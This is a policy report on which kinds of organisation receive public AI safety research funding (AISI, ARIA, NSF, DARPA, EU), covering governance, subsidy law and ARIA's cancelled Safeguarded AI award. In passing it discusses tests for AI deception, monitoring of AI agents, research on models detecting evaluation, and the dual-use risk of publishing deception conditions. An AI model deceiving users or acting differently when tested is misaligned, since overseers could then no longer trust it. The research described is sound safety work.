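# Companies, non-profits or universities: who should run publicly funded AI safety research, and how public benefit can be enforced

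## What changes when a company, a non-profit or a university runs the project?

AI safety research is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through misuse, through error or by pursuing aims that their developers never intended. AI companies do some of it. Governments also pay for it, both by employing researchers and by funding outside organisations. Two public bodies in Britain fund outside organisations: the AI Security Institute (AISI), funded by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), which started with £800 million and has considerable freedom to choose its projects.

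A for-profit company, a non-profit and a university might all propose the same experiment for public funding, and even employ the same people at different points in their careers. But they differ in what happens to the results and in what they are likely to do next.

### The three forms

A for-profit company belongs to shareholders, who may take its profits. A non-profit may earn a surplus too, but may not pay it out to owners or managers. Economists call this rule the non-distribution constraint. For its funding round, AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) defined a non-profit as a registered body that works for collective, public or social benefit, such as a British charity, and an academic institution as one that can receive money from its country's main research funder.

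In outline, and with English law as the model, the forms compare like this:

| | For-profit company | Non-profit | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take a surplus | Shareholders | Nobody | Nobody, if it is a charity |
| Who controls it | Directors, whom shareholders can replace | Trustees or a similar board | A governing body |
| What its leaders owe by law | The company's success, for shareholders' benefit | The organisation's stated purposes | Its charitable purposes, including education |
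| How staff gain | Salary, often shares | Salary, and belief in the mission | Salary, job security, reputation from publishing |
| Where further money comes from | Investors and customers | Donors, grants and fees | Research funders and student fees |

The legal duties differ less starkly than they appear to in the table. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a British company director must do what he or she honestly thinks will best promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in a for-profit company are the shareholders. The director must also "have regard" to employees, suppliers, the community and the environment, but the shareholders' benefit remains the goal. The Act's official notes use the phrase "enlightened shareholder value" for this approach. Directors can therefore give away a useful safety tool if they believe that doing so helps the company, perhaps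 by attracting staff or reassuring customers. However, such reasons can lapse when the business changes, which is a problem for a public funder.

Charity trustees have a different goal. They must pursue the purposes in the charity's governing document and no others, according to the Charity Commission's *The essential trustee*, the regulator's guidance for England and Wales. Trustees almost always work unpaid, and those who spend money on the wrong purposes may have to repay it themselves. Nor can they usually rewrite the purposes wholesale, and most charities need the Commission's permission to change them at all. (A charity can take the legal form of a company. Section 172 then points its directors towards the charity's purposes instead of its members' benefit.)

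How much protection this gives depends on how the charity's purposes are worded. The Charity Commission accepts broad purposes, and a charity that exists to advance computer science could presumably move from safety work to making AI systems more powerful without breaching that purpose.

The Office for Students' *Regulatory advice 5* (2018) explains that an English university that is a charity has trustees, who are the members of its governing body, and must use all its assets for charitable purposes. Most such universities are "exempt" charities, so they answer to the Office for Students, the higher education regulator, instead of registering with the Charity Commission. A funder choosing between a university and a small research charity is therefore often choosing between two bodies under much the same law. The bigger differences are that a university has broader purposes, with safety one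 topic among hundreds, and that the two reward people and cover their costs differently.

### Staff and money

*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the decades of job security in academia with the "fortune-making equity" of industry. Academic careers also reward published papers, which makes it hard to assemble a team of engineers who will spend years on a dataset or a piece of shared software. Non-profits cannot offer shares, and they usually cannot offer a job for life. Marblestone and colleagues, two of whom founded the organisation whose hiring they describe, say that their non-profits have still recruited heads of academic departments and people who helped found corporate laboratories, though they struggle to compete with large technology companies for some of the best-paid posts. Most of that organisation's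 projects lie outside AI. A safety non-profit is often bidding for the people AI companies want most, so recruitment may be a bigger obstacle there than they found.

After the public award runs out, the need for money shapes what an organisation does. A start-up has to raise more investment, win users or increase revenue, while a non-profit has to persuade donors and other funders to support it.

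Universities lose money on research and make some of it back on teaching. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026) covers 128 institutions in England and Northern Ireland. Their research brought in £10.9 billion against a full cost of £16.4 billion, so they recovered 66.6% of the cost. Teaching without public funding, mostly of overseas students, made a surplus of £3.6 billion, which covered part of the shortfall. That income looks fragile, because the number of overseas students on taught postgraduate courses fell by 14.7% in the same year.

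"Full cost" here includes a margin that universities need for long-term investment, so not all of the gap is cash spending. The margin averages 7.3% of costs across all activities. If the same rate applies to research, excluding the margin would cut the gap by about £1.2 billion, leaving more than £4 billion.

No group of outside sponsors covers the full cost of the university research it supports. Research councils, the main public funders of academic science, covered 69.8%, industry 76.5% and British charities 55.8%. This means a university's bid may look cheap because overseas students are paying part of the cost. ARIA avoids this problem by offering universities 100% of the full cost, partly because some universities can afford to subsidise research and others cannot.

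### Hybrids

Several kinds of organisation sit between the three main forms.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is an American example. The Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that is meant to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly. The Code requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that a Delaware court has held that directors need not seek the highest sale price to the exclusion of that benefit.

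Britain has a company form for social purposes called the community interest company (CIC). CICs have their own regulator and an asset lock, which legally bars them from transferring their assets to private owners, even when they close.

An affiliated non-profit has its own board and legal identity but depends on a company or university for staff, money or licences. This can give a small team access to expensive equipment, but it may also make the board less free to disagree with the company or university.

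A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited team that builds one scientific tool or dataset. Marblestone and colleagues set theirs up as non-profit start-ups with 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million in funding and a life of three to seven years. The term "FRO" describes only how the team works, so a funder can't infer from it what will happen when the project ends. The project might become a permanent foundation, a state service or a commercial firm, and the public's access to the tool could differ greatly between them.

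### Grants, contracts and equity

The type of recipient also affects whether the money comes as a grant or a contract. A grant supports work that the recipient has proposed. AISI distinguishes grants from both unrestricted gifts and contracts: the recipient signs a funding agreement with conditions on reporting, deliverables and payment, and if the project fails, the funder may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Under a contract, the funder buys a specified piece of work, and the seller can make a profit. ARIA's contracts allow a profit of up to 10%, while its grants cover only costs.

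An equity investment buys a share of the company, which becomes more valuable if the company grows. This gives the funder a financial interest in commercial success that a grant-maker does not have. AISI's programme, which pools money from several funders, typically gives grants to universities and non-profits, while companies may receive venture capital in return for a stake.

The rules on openness can also differ. AISI told applicants that grant and venture funders might have different expectations about publication, and that projects with venture money might involve extra considerations about commercial or sensitive information. Funding a company through equity may therefore make a project more secretive before anyone has discussed a particular result.

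British subsidy law complicates this further, since it looks at activity and ignores legal form. Any body that offers goods or services on a market is an "enterprise", and ARIA notes that a charity or a government agency can be one. A university is generally not an enterprise when it does ordinary academic research, but it becomes one for the purposes of a commercial job for, say, a drug company. The label has practical effects:

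- At AISI, an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in a certain class of subsidy over three financial years.
- At ARIA, an enterprise gets a grant for basic research but a research agreement for more mature technology. A university doing non-commercial work gets a grant for either.

### Why safety research is partly a public good

A public good is something many people can use at once, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Markets supply too little of such goods because people can benefit without paying.

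Suppose a team devises a test for deception, made up of situations in which an AI system has some reason to mislead its user and code that scores whether it does. Once the team publishes the test, any developer can run it without stopping others from doing the same. The test benefits people who have never heard of it but who use a system that its developer has fixed, and the team has no way to charge them.

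Now suppose the same team builds a monitoring product for a single bank. The software watches the bank's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and alerts staff when one behaves suspiciously. The bank pays for the product, and only the bank gets the alerts. Here the team can recover its costs from sales, and it has a good reason to keep its best detection methods from competitors.

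Safety research is partly a public good, to varying degrees. The bank's customers gain from the monitoring without paying for it. The published test can become less useful, because developers may train their systems on the situations it contains, deliberately or by accident. A good score then means little. A sensible team might withhold part of the test to prevent this, which would make it less of a public good.

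The same gap exists elsewhere in science. The Federation of American Scientists describes the tools and datasets that FROs build as "neither profitable nor publishable", so neither companies nor academics have much reason to make them. One FRO maintains Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Marblestone and colleagues credit Lean with helping Google DeepMind's AI programs to a silver medal in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so a commercial laboratory also benefited from a non-profit's open tool.

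Market undersupply of a good does not determine who should produce it. The cost of reading a million base pairs of DNA fell from more than $5,000 about two decades ago to under one cent now, which Marblestone and colleagues attribute to a mixture of a government-funded project, academic discovery and industrial innovation. A government can pay a company to make a public good, but it then has to make sure that the public gets it.

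### Five things "public benefit" can mean

In charity law, public benefit means roughly that an organisation's purpose is beneficial and reaches a sufficient section of the public. A research funder needs something more specific. It might want any of five things, and the deception test illustrates them all:

- Shared knowledge: other researchers can learn how the test works and improve on it.
- Safer AI systems: developers use it to find deceptive behaviour and correct it.
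- Restraint: the team withholds results that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.
- Fair access: a small developer or a regulator can get the test on the same terms as a large company.
- National economic gain: the work brings jobs, sales or tax revenue to the country that paid for it.

These goals soon conflict. To build a good test, the team has to learn which conditions make a system deceive. Publishing that knowledge helps other safety researchers, but it might also help someone train a system that deceives more effectively. A result is called dual-use when it helps with safety but could also help someone cause harm or build more capable systems. The team cannot be fully open about such a result while also exercising restraint, and a compromise such as sharing the details only with vetted laboratories makes access less fair.

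Seeking national gain causes a different problem, because it can conflict with releasing research freely. ARIA wants its funding to benefit both the UK and the world. Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but they owe a small royalty if they license it to a foreign entity, and must charge UK government bodies no more than any other customer. These terms bring in money only when there is something to license or sell. A patented deception test might earn royalties from abroad, but far more developers would use it if it were released freely. Free release looks better if the aim is safer systems, since British users rely heavily on AI systems from other countries.

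Even safety and fair access can conflict. A leading developer might offer the team confidential access to an unreleased system in return for first use of the findings. Accepting could make a very widely used product safer, but everyone else would have to wait for the findings.

Some of these goals are also much easier to write into an agreement than others. A goal is contractible if the funder can specify it in advance and verify it afterwards. "Publish the code within six months" is contractible, "make AI systems safer" is not, and "use good judgement about dangerous findings" is even less so. Even technical targets can be hard to set in advance. Marblestone and colleagues began with fixed numerical milestones but replaced them with goals that they revise several times a year. When an applicant asked AISI how it would make research outputs practical and accessible to the public, AISI pointed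 to its "actionability" criterion and offered no specific measures on accessibility.

A funder therefore has to decide whom to pay and what to require of them. If it mainly wants open code by a certain date, it can put that in the agreement and choose the recipient on competence and cost. If it is worried about a dangerous result that nobody can yet describe, the agreement will help less, and who controls the organisation when the result appears will matter much more.

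## Whom do public funders of AI safety research pay now?

Most public funders of AI safety research will consider companies, non-profits and universities, but they often pay companies differently. Eligibility also varies by programme, even at a single funder. AISI's first three funding programmes each had a different policy on companies.

### AISI's three programmes

The Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for research into what happens when AI spreads through hospitals, banks, workplaces and other institutions that people rely on. Universities, businesses and non-profits all applied. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that reviewers shortlisted 82 of more than 300 applications, and AISI chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000.

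Universities are named first on 17 of the 20 projects in the published list. The organisations named first on the other three are the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for AI, which is a charity), the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (a government regulator) and Newton's Tree, a health technology company. A few more businesses appear as partners. The announcement does not give the number of applications from companies, so it is unclear whether the reviewers preferred universities or simply received far more bids from them.

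AISI then narrowed eligibility to academic and non-profit bodies, from any country, for its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 as part of what the UK government called a £5 million programme. The fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research that would not happen without the money, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* listing. One of its stated aims was to "bridge the gap between AISI and academia", which may explain why companies could not apply, but isn't a general argument against funding them.

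The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, made companies eligible for funding again. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. Several governments, companies and charitable funders pooled their money, but only some of them would consider funding companies. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defined a for-profit applicant as "primarily a commercial entity" and warned that these applicants would face additional terms. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

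The programme offered support of three kinds:

- Grants, typically for universities and non-profits, usually ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, though the funders were prepared to consider larger sums.
- Computing credits from Amazon Web Services, worth up to £5 million in total according to the UK government, let researchers run experiments that few universities could afford.
- Venture capital, for companies willing to give up shares, was meant to speed up "commercial alignment solutions".

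The guidance describes the venture capital as investment from private funders. A company that took this route would therefore apparently give shares to private investors and not to the British state, even though AISI ran the competition. Those investors, who want a return, would then have more say over the company than the public body that helped to select it.

### Who won the Alignment Project's money

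The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded.

The total available rose from £15 million at launch to £27 million in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of that to OpenAI, so the fund includes money from AI companies as well as taxpayers. The average across 60 projects is £450,000 each. This figure is rough because the government described the £27 million as "available" for research, while the programme's website later described it as awarded.

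AISI's announcement doesn't sort the 60 winners by legal form. It describes three in detail, none of them a company. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system designed to be safe from the start. A team led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

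Some of the British money went abroad. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, reports that Britain's science department is paying five of the institute's researchers for two years to study whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. ARIA is stricter about location and requires most applicants to keep more than half of a project's costs and staff time in the UK.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI was saying on *The Alignment Project* website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to run further academic grant programmes. If "academic" is meant literally, companies will again be ineligible, and independent non-profits might be too. Across these programmes AISI has admitted companies, excluded them, admitted them on different terms and may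 now exclude them again, so it does not seem to have a settled view about which kind of organisation does the best safety research.

### What the grants pay for, and when

AISI's Alignment Project pays 100% of eligible costs, which can be less than the full cost to the recipient. It covers salaries, materials, software licences, travel and overheads that directly support the project, but not staff training or equipment intended mainly for use after the project ends. A large university can pay for these from other income, but a small non-profit with one or two grants may not have any.

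Companies and non-profits can either justify their own overhead rate to ARIA or have ARIA add 25% of labour costs and 5% of external costs. Under the second option, an organisation with £400,000 of salaries and £100,000 of outside services would receive £105,000 for overheads.

The timing of payments also favours universities, which can absorb delays much more easily than new organisations can. The Challenge Fund's original listing set payment for the end of the project, once the AI Security Institute (AISI) had approved a final report. A non-profit with a £200,000 grant might have had to find a year's salaries before receiving anything. AISI's *Grants* page later allowed monthly payments in arrears, with one payment in advance in exceptional cases. ARIA pays quarterly in arrears.

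Short projects also make it harder for universities to recruit researchers. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and 6 to 24 months across the Alignment Project as a whole. Applicants complained that they were expected to start about two weeks after signing, which left no time to recruit. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into the timetable. Even so, an organisation with a permanent research team has an advantage over a professor who has to advertise a post.

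AISI and ARIA both sign agreements with organisations, so researchers who change jobs cannot automatically take their grants with them. AISI ends the agreement if the researcher moves to another university. ARIA may let the grant follow a key researcher if both employers agree, or let the original employer nominate a successor. AISI usually pairs independent researchers with a host organisation, which receives and manages the grant.

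### How British subsidy law limits payments

The *Subsidy Control Act 2022* restricts public support that could give one business an unfair advantage over its rivals. This helps explain why a company may struggle to get a grant that a university could easily accept. A funder has to work through four questions.

1. **Is the recipient an enterprise for this activity?** The test is what the recipient does, so a body with both commercial and non-commercial work is an enterprise only for the commercial part.
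2. **Is the money a subsidy?** It is one if a public authority gives an enterprise an economic advantage that is not available to everyone and that could affect competition, trade or investment. Paying a normal market price for a service is generally not a subsidy, because the seller gains nothing that an ordinary customer would not have given it.
3. **Does the subsidy fit within the small-sums exemption?** The Act calls this exemption "minimal financial assistance". An enterprise can receive up to £315,000 of such assistance, counting the current financial year so far and the two before it. Companies under common control share one allowance.
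4. **If not, can the funder justify the subsidy in another way?** The Act allows larger subsidies, but the funder normally has to assess them against a set of principles. For example, the subsidy must address a real market failure or social problem, and must be no larger than necessary.

The £315,000 limit therefore applies only to the exemption, which is the easier route, and a company can receive more by other routes. AISI was stricter and told applicants that an enterprise above the limit might be ineligible. An enterprise with an unused allowance could accept a full £200,000 grant under the exemption, but not a second one within the same period. A £1 million grant would be more than three times the limit. Private venture capital doesn't count towards the limit, because a subsidy must come from public resources.

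AISI told academic and non-profit applicants that the limit generally would not apply to them. "Generally" matters here, because more safety non-profits may start selling their services. Take an imaginary charity that publishes research on deceptive AI and also sells safety evaluations to AI developers. It received £200,000 of minimal financial assistance in the financial year 2024–25 and £40,000 in 2025–26. In autumn 2026 it asks for another £150,000. The answer depends on what the money is for:

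- If the charity wants to improve the evaluations it sells, it is acting as an enterprise. It has used £240,000 of its allowance, so only £75,000 of the new grant fits.
- If it wants to do basic research and publish the results for anyone to use, it is probably not acting as an enterprise, and the limit doesn't apply. It would need to account for the two activities separately, so that the grant does not end up subsidising its sales.
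- If a public body simply buys an evaluation at the market price, there is probably no subsidy at all.

The charity could also wait until April 2027, when the £200,000 from 2024–25 drops out of the calculation, leaving more than enough room for the whole grant.

A company doing basic research with no product in view might argue that it isn't an enterprise for that project, but this is harder to argue if the company plans to sell what it learns. ARIA normally welcomes companies, non-profits and universities, on the grounds that breakthroughs often need a mix of academic and industrial skills. However, it barred both companies and universities from one £18 million safety award.

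### Canada

Canada sends much of its safety research money through a charity. The government set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research charity that already ran Canada's national programme of AI professorships, manages the institute's outside research programme.

CIFAR also joined the Alignment Project. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) advertised the competition to researchers on CIFAR's behalf. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that the coalition chose four Canadian researchers and that CIFAR's programme funded the two projects by Amii fellows. Both fellows hold CIFAR professorships. This group is too small to reveal a policy on companies, but the money did pass from a government to a charity and then to academics the charity already supported.

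The arrangement lets a government use an expert body that already knows the field, but that body's rules and habits also affect who gets funded. A charity with long-standing links to universities will find good academics easily, but may be slower to notice a promising start-up.

### The United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science, accepts proposals from companies, non-profits and universities in principle. Its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* (2024) sets a higher bar for unsolicited proposals from companies, which NSF may fund when the project is of national concern, uses special resources or is especially good. Ordinary grants cover direct costs and a negotiated share of overheads, but not profit. NSF also generally forbids applicants from offering to pay part of a project's costs, so a rich university can't improve its chances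 that way.

Individual funding calls can have narrower eligibility rules. NSF's main AI safety competition, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023), accepted applications only from universities and non-profit research bodies, so companies could not lead a project.

NSF has since moved towards independent teams with Tech Labs, an initiative it announced in December 2025 to support full-time research teams outside the usual university structure. NSF plans to give the teams considerable freedom and pay them as they reach milestones. It wants them to go beyond papers and datasets and develop technology to the point where private investors will take over. Tech Labs isn't specific to AI safety, and the aim of attracting investors fits some safety work badly. For example, a free public test for deception probably couldn't attract them, although a monitoring product could.

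The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, chooses teams more for their ability than for their members' legal form. Its programme on attacks that fool AI systems, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, included Google, IBM, the University of Chicago and the non-profit MITRE, among others. The teams released testing tools and data for anyone to use, so private companies helped produce a public good.

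DARPA can use ordinary contracts, cooperative agreements or more flexible deals called "other transactions". Legal form does come into some of these. Under section 4022 of Title 10 of the *United States Code*, a prototype project normally has to meet one of several conditions:

- a non-profit research institution, or a company that does little conventional defence contracting, plays a significant part;
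- all the significant participants outside government are small businesses or companies of that kind;
- private participants pay at least a third of the cost.

A large defence contractor working alone may therefore have to contribute a third, while a start-up or a team with a non-profit partner can avoid doing so. (A senior official can also approve an exception.)

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't pay the companies, universities and non-profits in the consortium it formed in 2024 to work on AI safety measurement. They take part under cooperative research and development agreements, which by law allow a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property, but not money. This suits a company that wants influence over testing standards and can cover its own costs, but a small non-profit with just as much to contribute may be unable to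 spare the staff.

### The European Union

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021–27, is open to companies, non-profits and universities, usually in teams drawn from several countries. Its founding law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/695*, allows grants to cover up to 100% of eligible costs for research. For "innovation actions", which bring a product or process closer to market, the limit is 70% for companies but still 100% for non-profits. The regulation counts a body as non-profit if its legal form makes it so or if it is legally barred from distributing profits to its members (the non-distribution constraint). On an innovation project with €1 million in eligible costs, a non-profit could therefore receive up to €300,000 more than a company.

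The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose AI models, also buys safety work directly. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help in assessing risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Companies, non-profits and universities could bid alone or together, competing on quality and price. Since the winner sells a service, it can include a profit in its price.

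When a member state funds research itself, EU state-aid law applies. Horizon grants managed by the Commission fall outside it because they do not come from a member state's own resources. The Commission's *Framework for State aid for research and development and innovation* (2022) defines a research organisation by its main goal, which must be to carry out research independently or to spread the results widely through teaching, publication or knowledge transfer. Legal form doesn't matter, so a privately owned institute could in theory qualify, as long as companies with a decisive influence over it do not get preferential access to its results.

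Under that last condition, a research institute would risk losing its status if a large AI developer effectively controlled it and saw its findings before anyone else, even if the institute never paid a dividend.

The Commission also allows some commercial work. If a research organisation spends no more than 20% of its annual capacity on economic activity, and that activity is closely tied to its main research, the state can treat all its funding as non-economic. An institute with 50 researchers could put ten of them on paid evaluations that used the same equipment and skills. If it put 20 on such work, it would have to separate the commercial costs and income from the rest, and funding for the commercial side could count as state aid.

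For companies, the usual limits on public funding depend on how close the research is to market. The EU's *General Block Exemption Regulation* lets states pay up to 100% of the cost of fundamental research, 50% for industrial research and 25% for experimental development, with additions for smaller firms and for collaboration. The EU also exempts small sums, up to €300,000 over three years from any one member state, which is close to the British figure. Because the rate for fundamental research is higher, the law is no great obstacle to paying a company for basic safety work. A company is more likely to run into the limits once it starts turning that work into a product.

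| Funder or programme | Eligible forms | Instrument | Share of costs paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Challenge Fund | Universities and non-profits | Grant | Fitted to each proposal, up to £200,000 |
| AISI Alignment Project | All three | Grants for universities and non-profits; typically equity investment for companies | 100% of eligible costs for grants |
| ARIA | All three, unless a call says otherwise | Grant or research contract | 100% of eligible costs, plus up to 10% profit on contracts |
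| CIFAR, within the Alignment Project | All three under the project's general rules | Grant | 100% of eligible costs under the project's general rules |
| NSF, ordinary grants | All three, though some calls exclude companies | Grant | Direct costs and negotiated overheads, no profit |
| DARPA | All three | Contract, cooperative agreement or "other transaction" | Negotiated; private participants may have to pay a third of some prototype projects |
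| NIST consortium | All three | Cooperative research agreement | No cash |
| Horizon Europe | All three | Grant | Up to 100% for research; up to 70% for companies on innovation actions |
| European AI Office | All three | Service contract | Agreed price |

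## Why did ARIA bar both companies and universities from an £18 million safety award?

ARIA normally funds companies, non-profits and universities. In 2025 it offered £18 million to a single organisation to host the most sensitive part of its Safeguarded AI programme. It excluded for-profit companies and universities because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. The host had to be a non-profit with a board whose only job was to make sure the technology served humanity. ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a host, so nobody has tried the model.

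### What the money was for

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme to produce AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees of safety. For example, the operator of an electricity grid might want AI to balance supply and demand. Under the original plan, human experts with AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the grid and precise rules about what must never happen. A very powerful AI system, sealed off from the outside world throughout, would then devise a control program and a proof that the program obeys the rules, or that the chance of its breaking them is below a set limit. Separate software would check the proof before the operator received the control program.

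ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas:

- TA1 would build open-source tools for writing the models and checking the proofs.
- TA2 would build the machine learning: AI that could help write the models, reason about them, check plans for safety and train the control programs.
- TA3 would try out the results in fields such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials.

ARIA worried most about TA2. In its April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), it warned of "substantial misuse risks" if the research succeeded. An AI system that can model a power grid well enough to run it could presumably also help someone attack it.

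As early as August 2024, ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) invited people to help create a single non-profit to do the TA2 research in a secure environment. ARIA wanted a non-profit that could be trusted to keep some results back, whereas funders often choose non-profits because they want results that anyone can use. Much of the work would not be public by default, and ARIA expected the organisation to protect most of its inventions as trade secrets, since a patent has to describe the invention publicly.

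### The bar and the way round it

ARIA ran the competition in two stages. In the first, up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. The second stage offered the £18 million, and teams could enter it even if they had not won money in the first.

ARIA admitted that it did not know which governance structure would be best, and it used the first stage partly to find out. It was willing to pay for legal and accounting advice on setting up an organisation, which its grants don't normally cover. It also kept the right to share one team's general ideas about governance with the others.

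ARIA explained the bar in one sentence, in a footnote to both calls, without specifying which standards a company or a university would fail to meet. However, its other requirements give a good idea. ARIA wanted a board with the "sole mission" of ensuring that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. Neither a company's board nor a university's could make TA2 its sole mission, because company directors also have shareholders to think about, and a university's governing body is responsible for everything from medical schools to student housing.

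Security concerns probably counted more heavily against universities than against companies. The host had to prevent leaks of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and even of specific ideas for algorithms. That is difficult at a university, where researchers build careers by publishing and visitors come and go. Some companies are very good at keeping secrets, and a large AI developer may well have better security than a non-profit that is a few months old. The greater danger with a company was presumably that it would release or sell something profitable that it should have held back.

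ARIA funds many companies, so the bar was not a general objection to them. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, report a dispute over how much of that funding has gone to American companies. The bar applied only to the organisation that would carry out the TA2 research, so companies and universities could still take part in other ways. An AI developer, an infrastructure company or a university could set up an affiliated non-profit to do the research, and the two could even share a brand if their boards and legal structures were separate. ARIA also gave companies a commercial reason to take part, since TA2 could open new markets for their AI. For universities, it pointed to the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre, and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of the kind of body they might help create.

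A separate board might not have made a non-profit independent of the company that set it up. For example, an AI developer could set up a non-profit for TA2, lend it 20 engineers and license its best model to it. A year later, the non-profit's board might decide that a new training method is too dangerous to share, even with the developer, which wants to use the method in its own products. The board would be legally free to refuse, but its members would know when they voted that the developer could recall its engineers or decline to renew the licence.

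A non-profit with no parent company might have faced a milder version of the same problem. The TA2 plan involved further training an existing frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems available). Companies own most of these models, so the non-profit would have needed a developer's permission unless it could make do with a model whose weights anyone can download.

### What applicants had to explain

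ARIA's June call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), allowed up to 10 pages in the full application for technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation. ARIA did not publish weights for its selection criteria, but the page limits suggest that an applicant with a brilliant research plan but a vague account of its governance would have struggled.

Applicants first had to choose a legal form and explain how it would stop future profits from compromising the mission. ARIA's suggestions included a trust, a charitable incorporated organisation and a community interest company without shareholders. It also asked how applicants would make important features, such as non-profit status, "as far as possible, immutable". This was sensible for a new organisation that might soon own something very valuable, because its leaders could face strong pressure to convert it into a company. Applicants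 could fix their non-profit status and still leave the research plan open to change, which is wiser in a field that moves this fast.

Applicants also had to describe the board's powers, how its members would be chosen and replaced, and what incentives they would face. The power to replace members matters a great deal for an affiliated non-profit, because a board that the parent company can dismiss is not very independent, even if it is formally separate. ARIA required separate boards but left applicants to propose who would appoint them.

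On intellectual property, ARIA set no fixed requirements for TA2. Applicants could start from its standard terms and argue for changes. They had to say when they would patent an invention, keep it secret or release it openly, and how they would prevent it from leaving the organisation and its mission. ARIA had several ways of leaving in mind:

- The organisation might restructure, and its successor might have different aims.
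- Staff might start a spin-off company and take the technology with them.
- The organisation might grant an exclusive licence, which gives one outside body the sole right to use an invention.

The exclusive licence is the easiest of these to miss, because a non-profit could keep its charitable purposes, its board and legal ownership of every invention, and still transfer nearly everything of value by licensing all the inventions to one company.

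The host also needed a process for deciding whether to publish scientific papers, grant commercial licences, share model weights or give access through an API, which lets outsiders use a system without getting a copy of it. The process would apply even to requests from other teams in the programme. ARIA planned to have some of its other researchers look for weaknesses in these procedures. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes the six teams in that part of the programme, whose backgrounds include economics, law and philosophy. They would have brought a useful outside view, although they also depended on ARIA for money.

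For security, ARIA referred applicants to a study by RAND, an American research organisation, on how to protect model weights. Other questions covered staff incentives, how to keep most of the work in Britain, and how to cooperate with foreign institutes and AI companies without encouraging a race.

ARIA relied so heavily on the organisation's structure because a grant agreement could cover technical milestones and quarterly reports, but not dangerous discoveries nobody had made yet. The award would also have ended in 2027, while the technology and the risk of misuse would have remained, leaving the public to depend mainly on the board.

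### Raising £3.6 million while staying independent

Each applicant needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other sources, equal to 20% of ARIA's £18 million award, which would have brought the total budget to at least £21.6 million. The promises could be conditional on winning. Applicants had 14 weeks to secure them between the June call and the 1 October deadline, or about six months if they had started when ARIA gave the figure for outside funding in April.

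The money was meant to pay for non-research running costs and add to the research budget. ARIA also wanted the organisation to become independent of ARIA. That is a reasonable aim, since a non-profit with one funder has to worry about what the funder wants and may have to close when the grant ends.

But outside money creates the same worry about somebody else, and ARIA asked applicants how they would obtain enough money and computing power without compromising their governance. None of the likely sources was ideal:

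- AI developers had the money and the computers, but they also had the most to gain from early access to the results.
- Investors would want a return. A charity can't sell them shares, so they might ask for an exclusive licence or a stake in a spin-off, which were two of the things ARIA was trying to prevent.
- Philanthropists would not need a return, but many have firm views on AI and might stop giving if they disagreed with the board.

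Whoever provided the £3.6 million could have gained influence over the board, even though it was only a sixth of the budget. ARIA's funding would have ended after 2027 unless it made a new award, and that backer might then have been the largest remaining funder. Applicants could have reduced this risk by taking smaller sums from several donors and giving none of them a say in appointing the board, but arranging this within a few months would have been much harder than finding one rich backer.

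ARIA assessed fundraising and governance under the same criterion, so an applicant backed by a large technology company could have looked strong on fundraising but weak on governance. The fundraising requirement may also have put off good researchers who had no contacts among wealthy donors. That would be a serious loss, because ARIA had already excluded most of the organisations able to do the work.

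### The first-stage winners and the cancellation

In the June call, ARIA said it had funded "a handful of teams" in the first stage. Its later summary of the competition gives only the maximum number of teams, five. ARIA did not name the winners in either account or say whether they were new groups, company affiliates or university partnerships, so it is hard to know who found the offer attractive.

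The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and results on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities TA2 was supposed to develop would soon exist anyway, so there was much less reason to fund a dedicated team.

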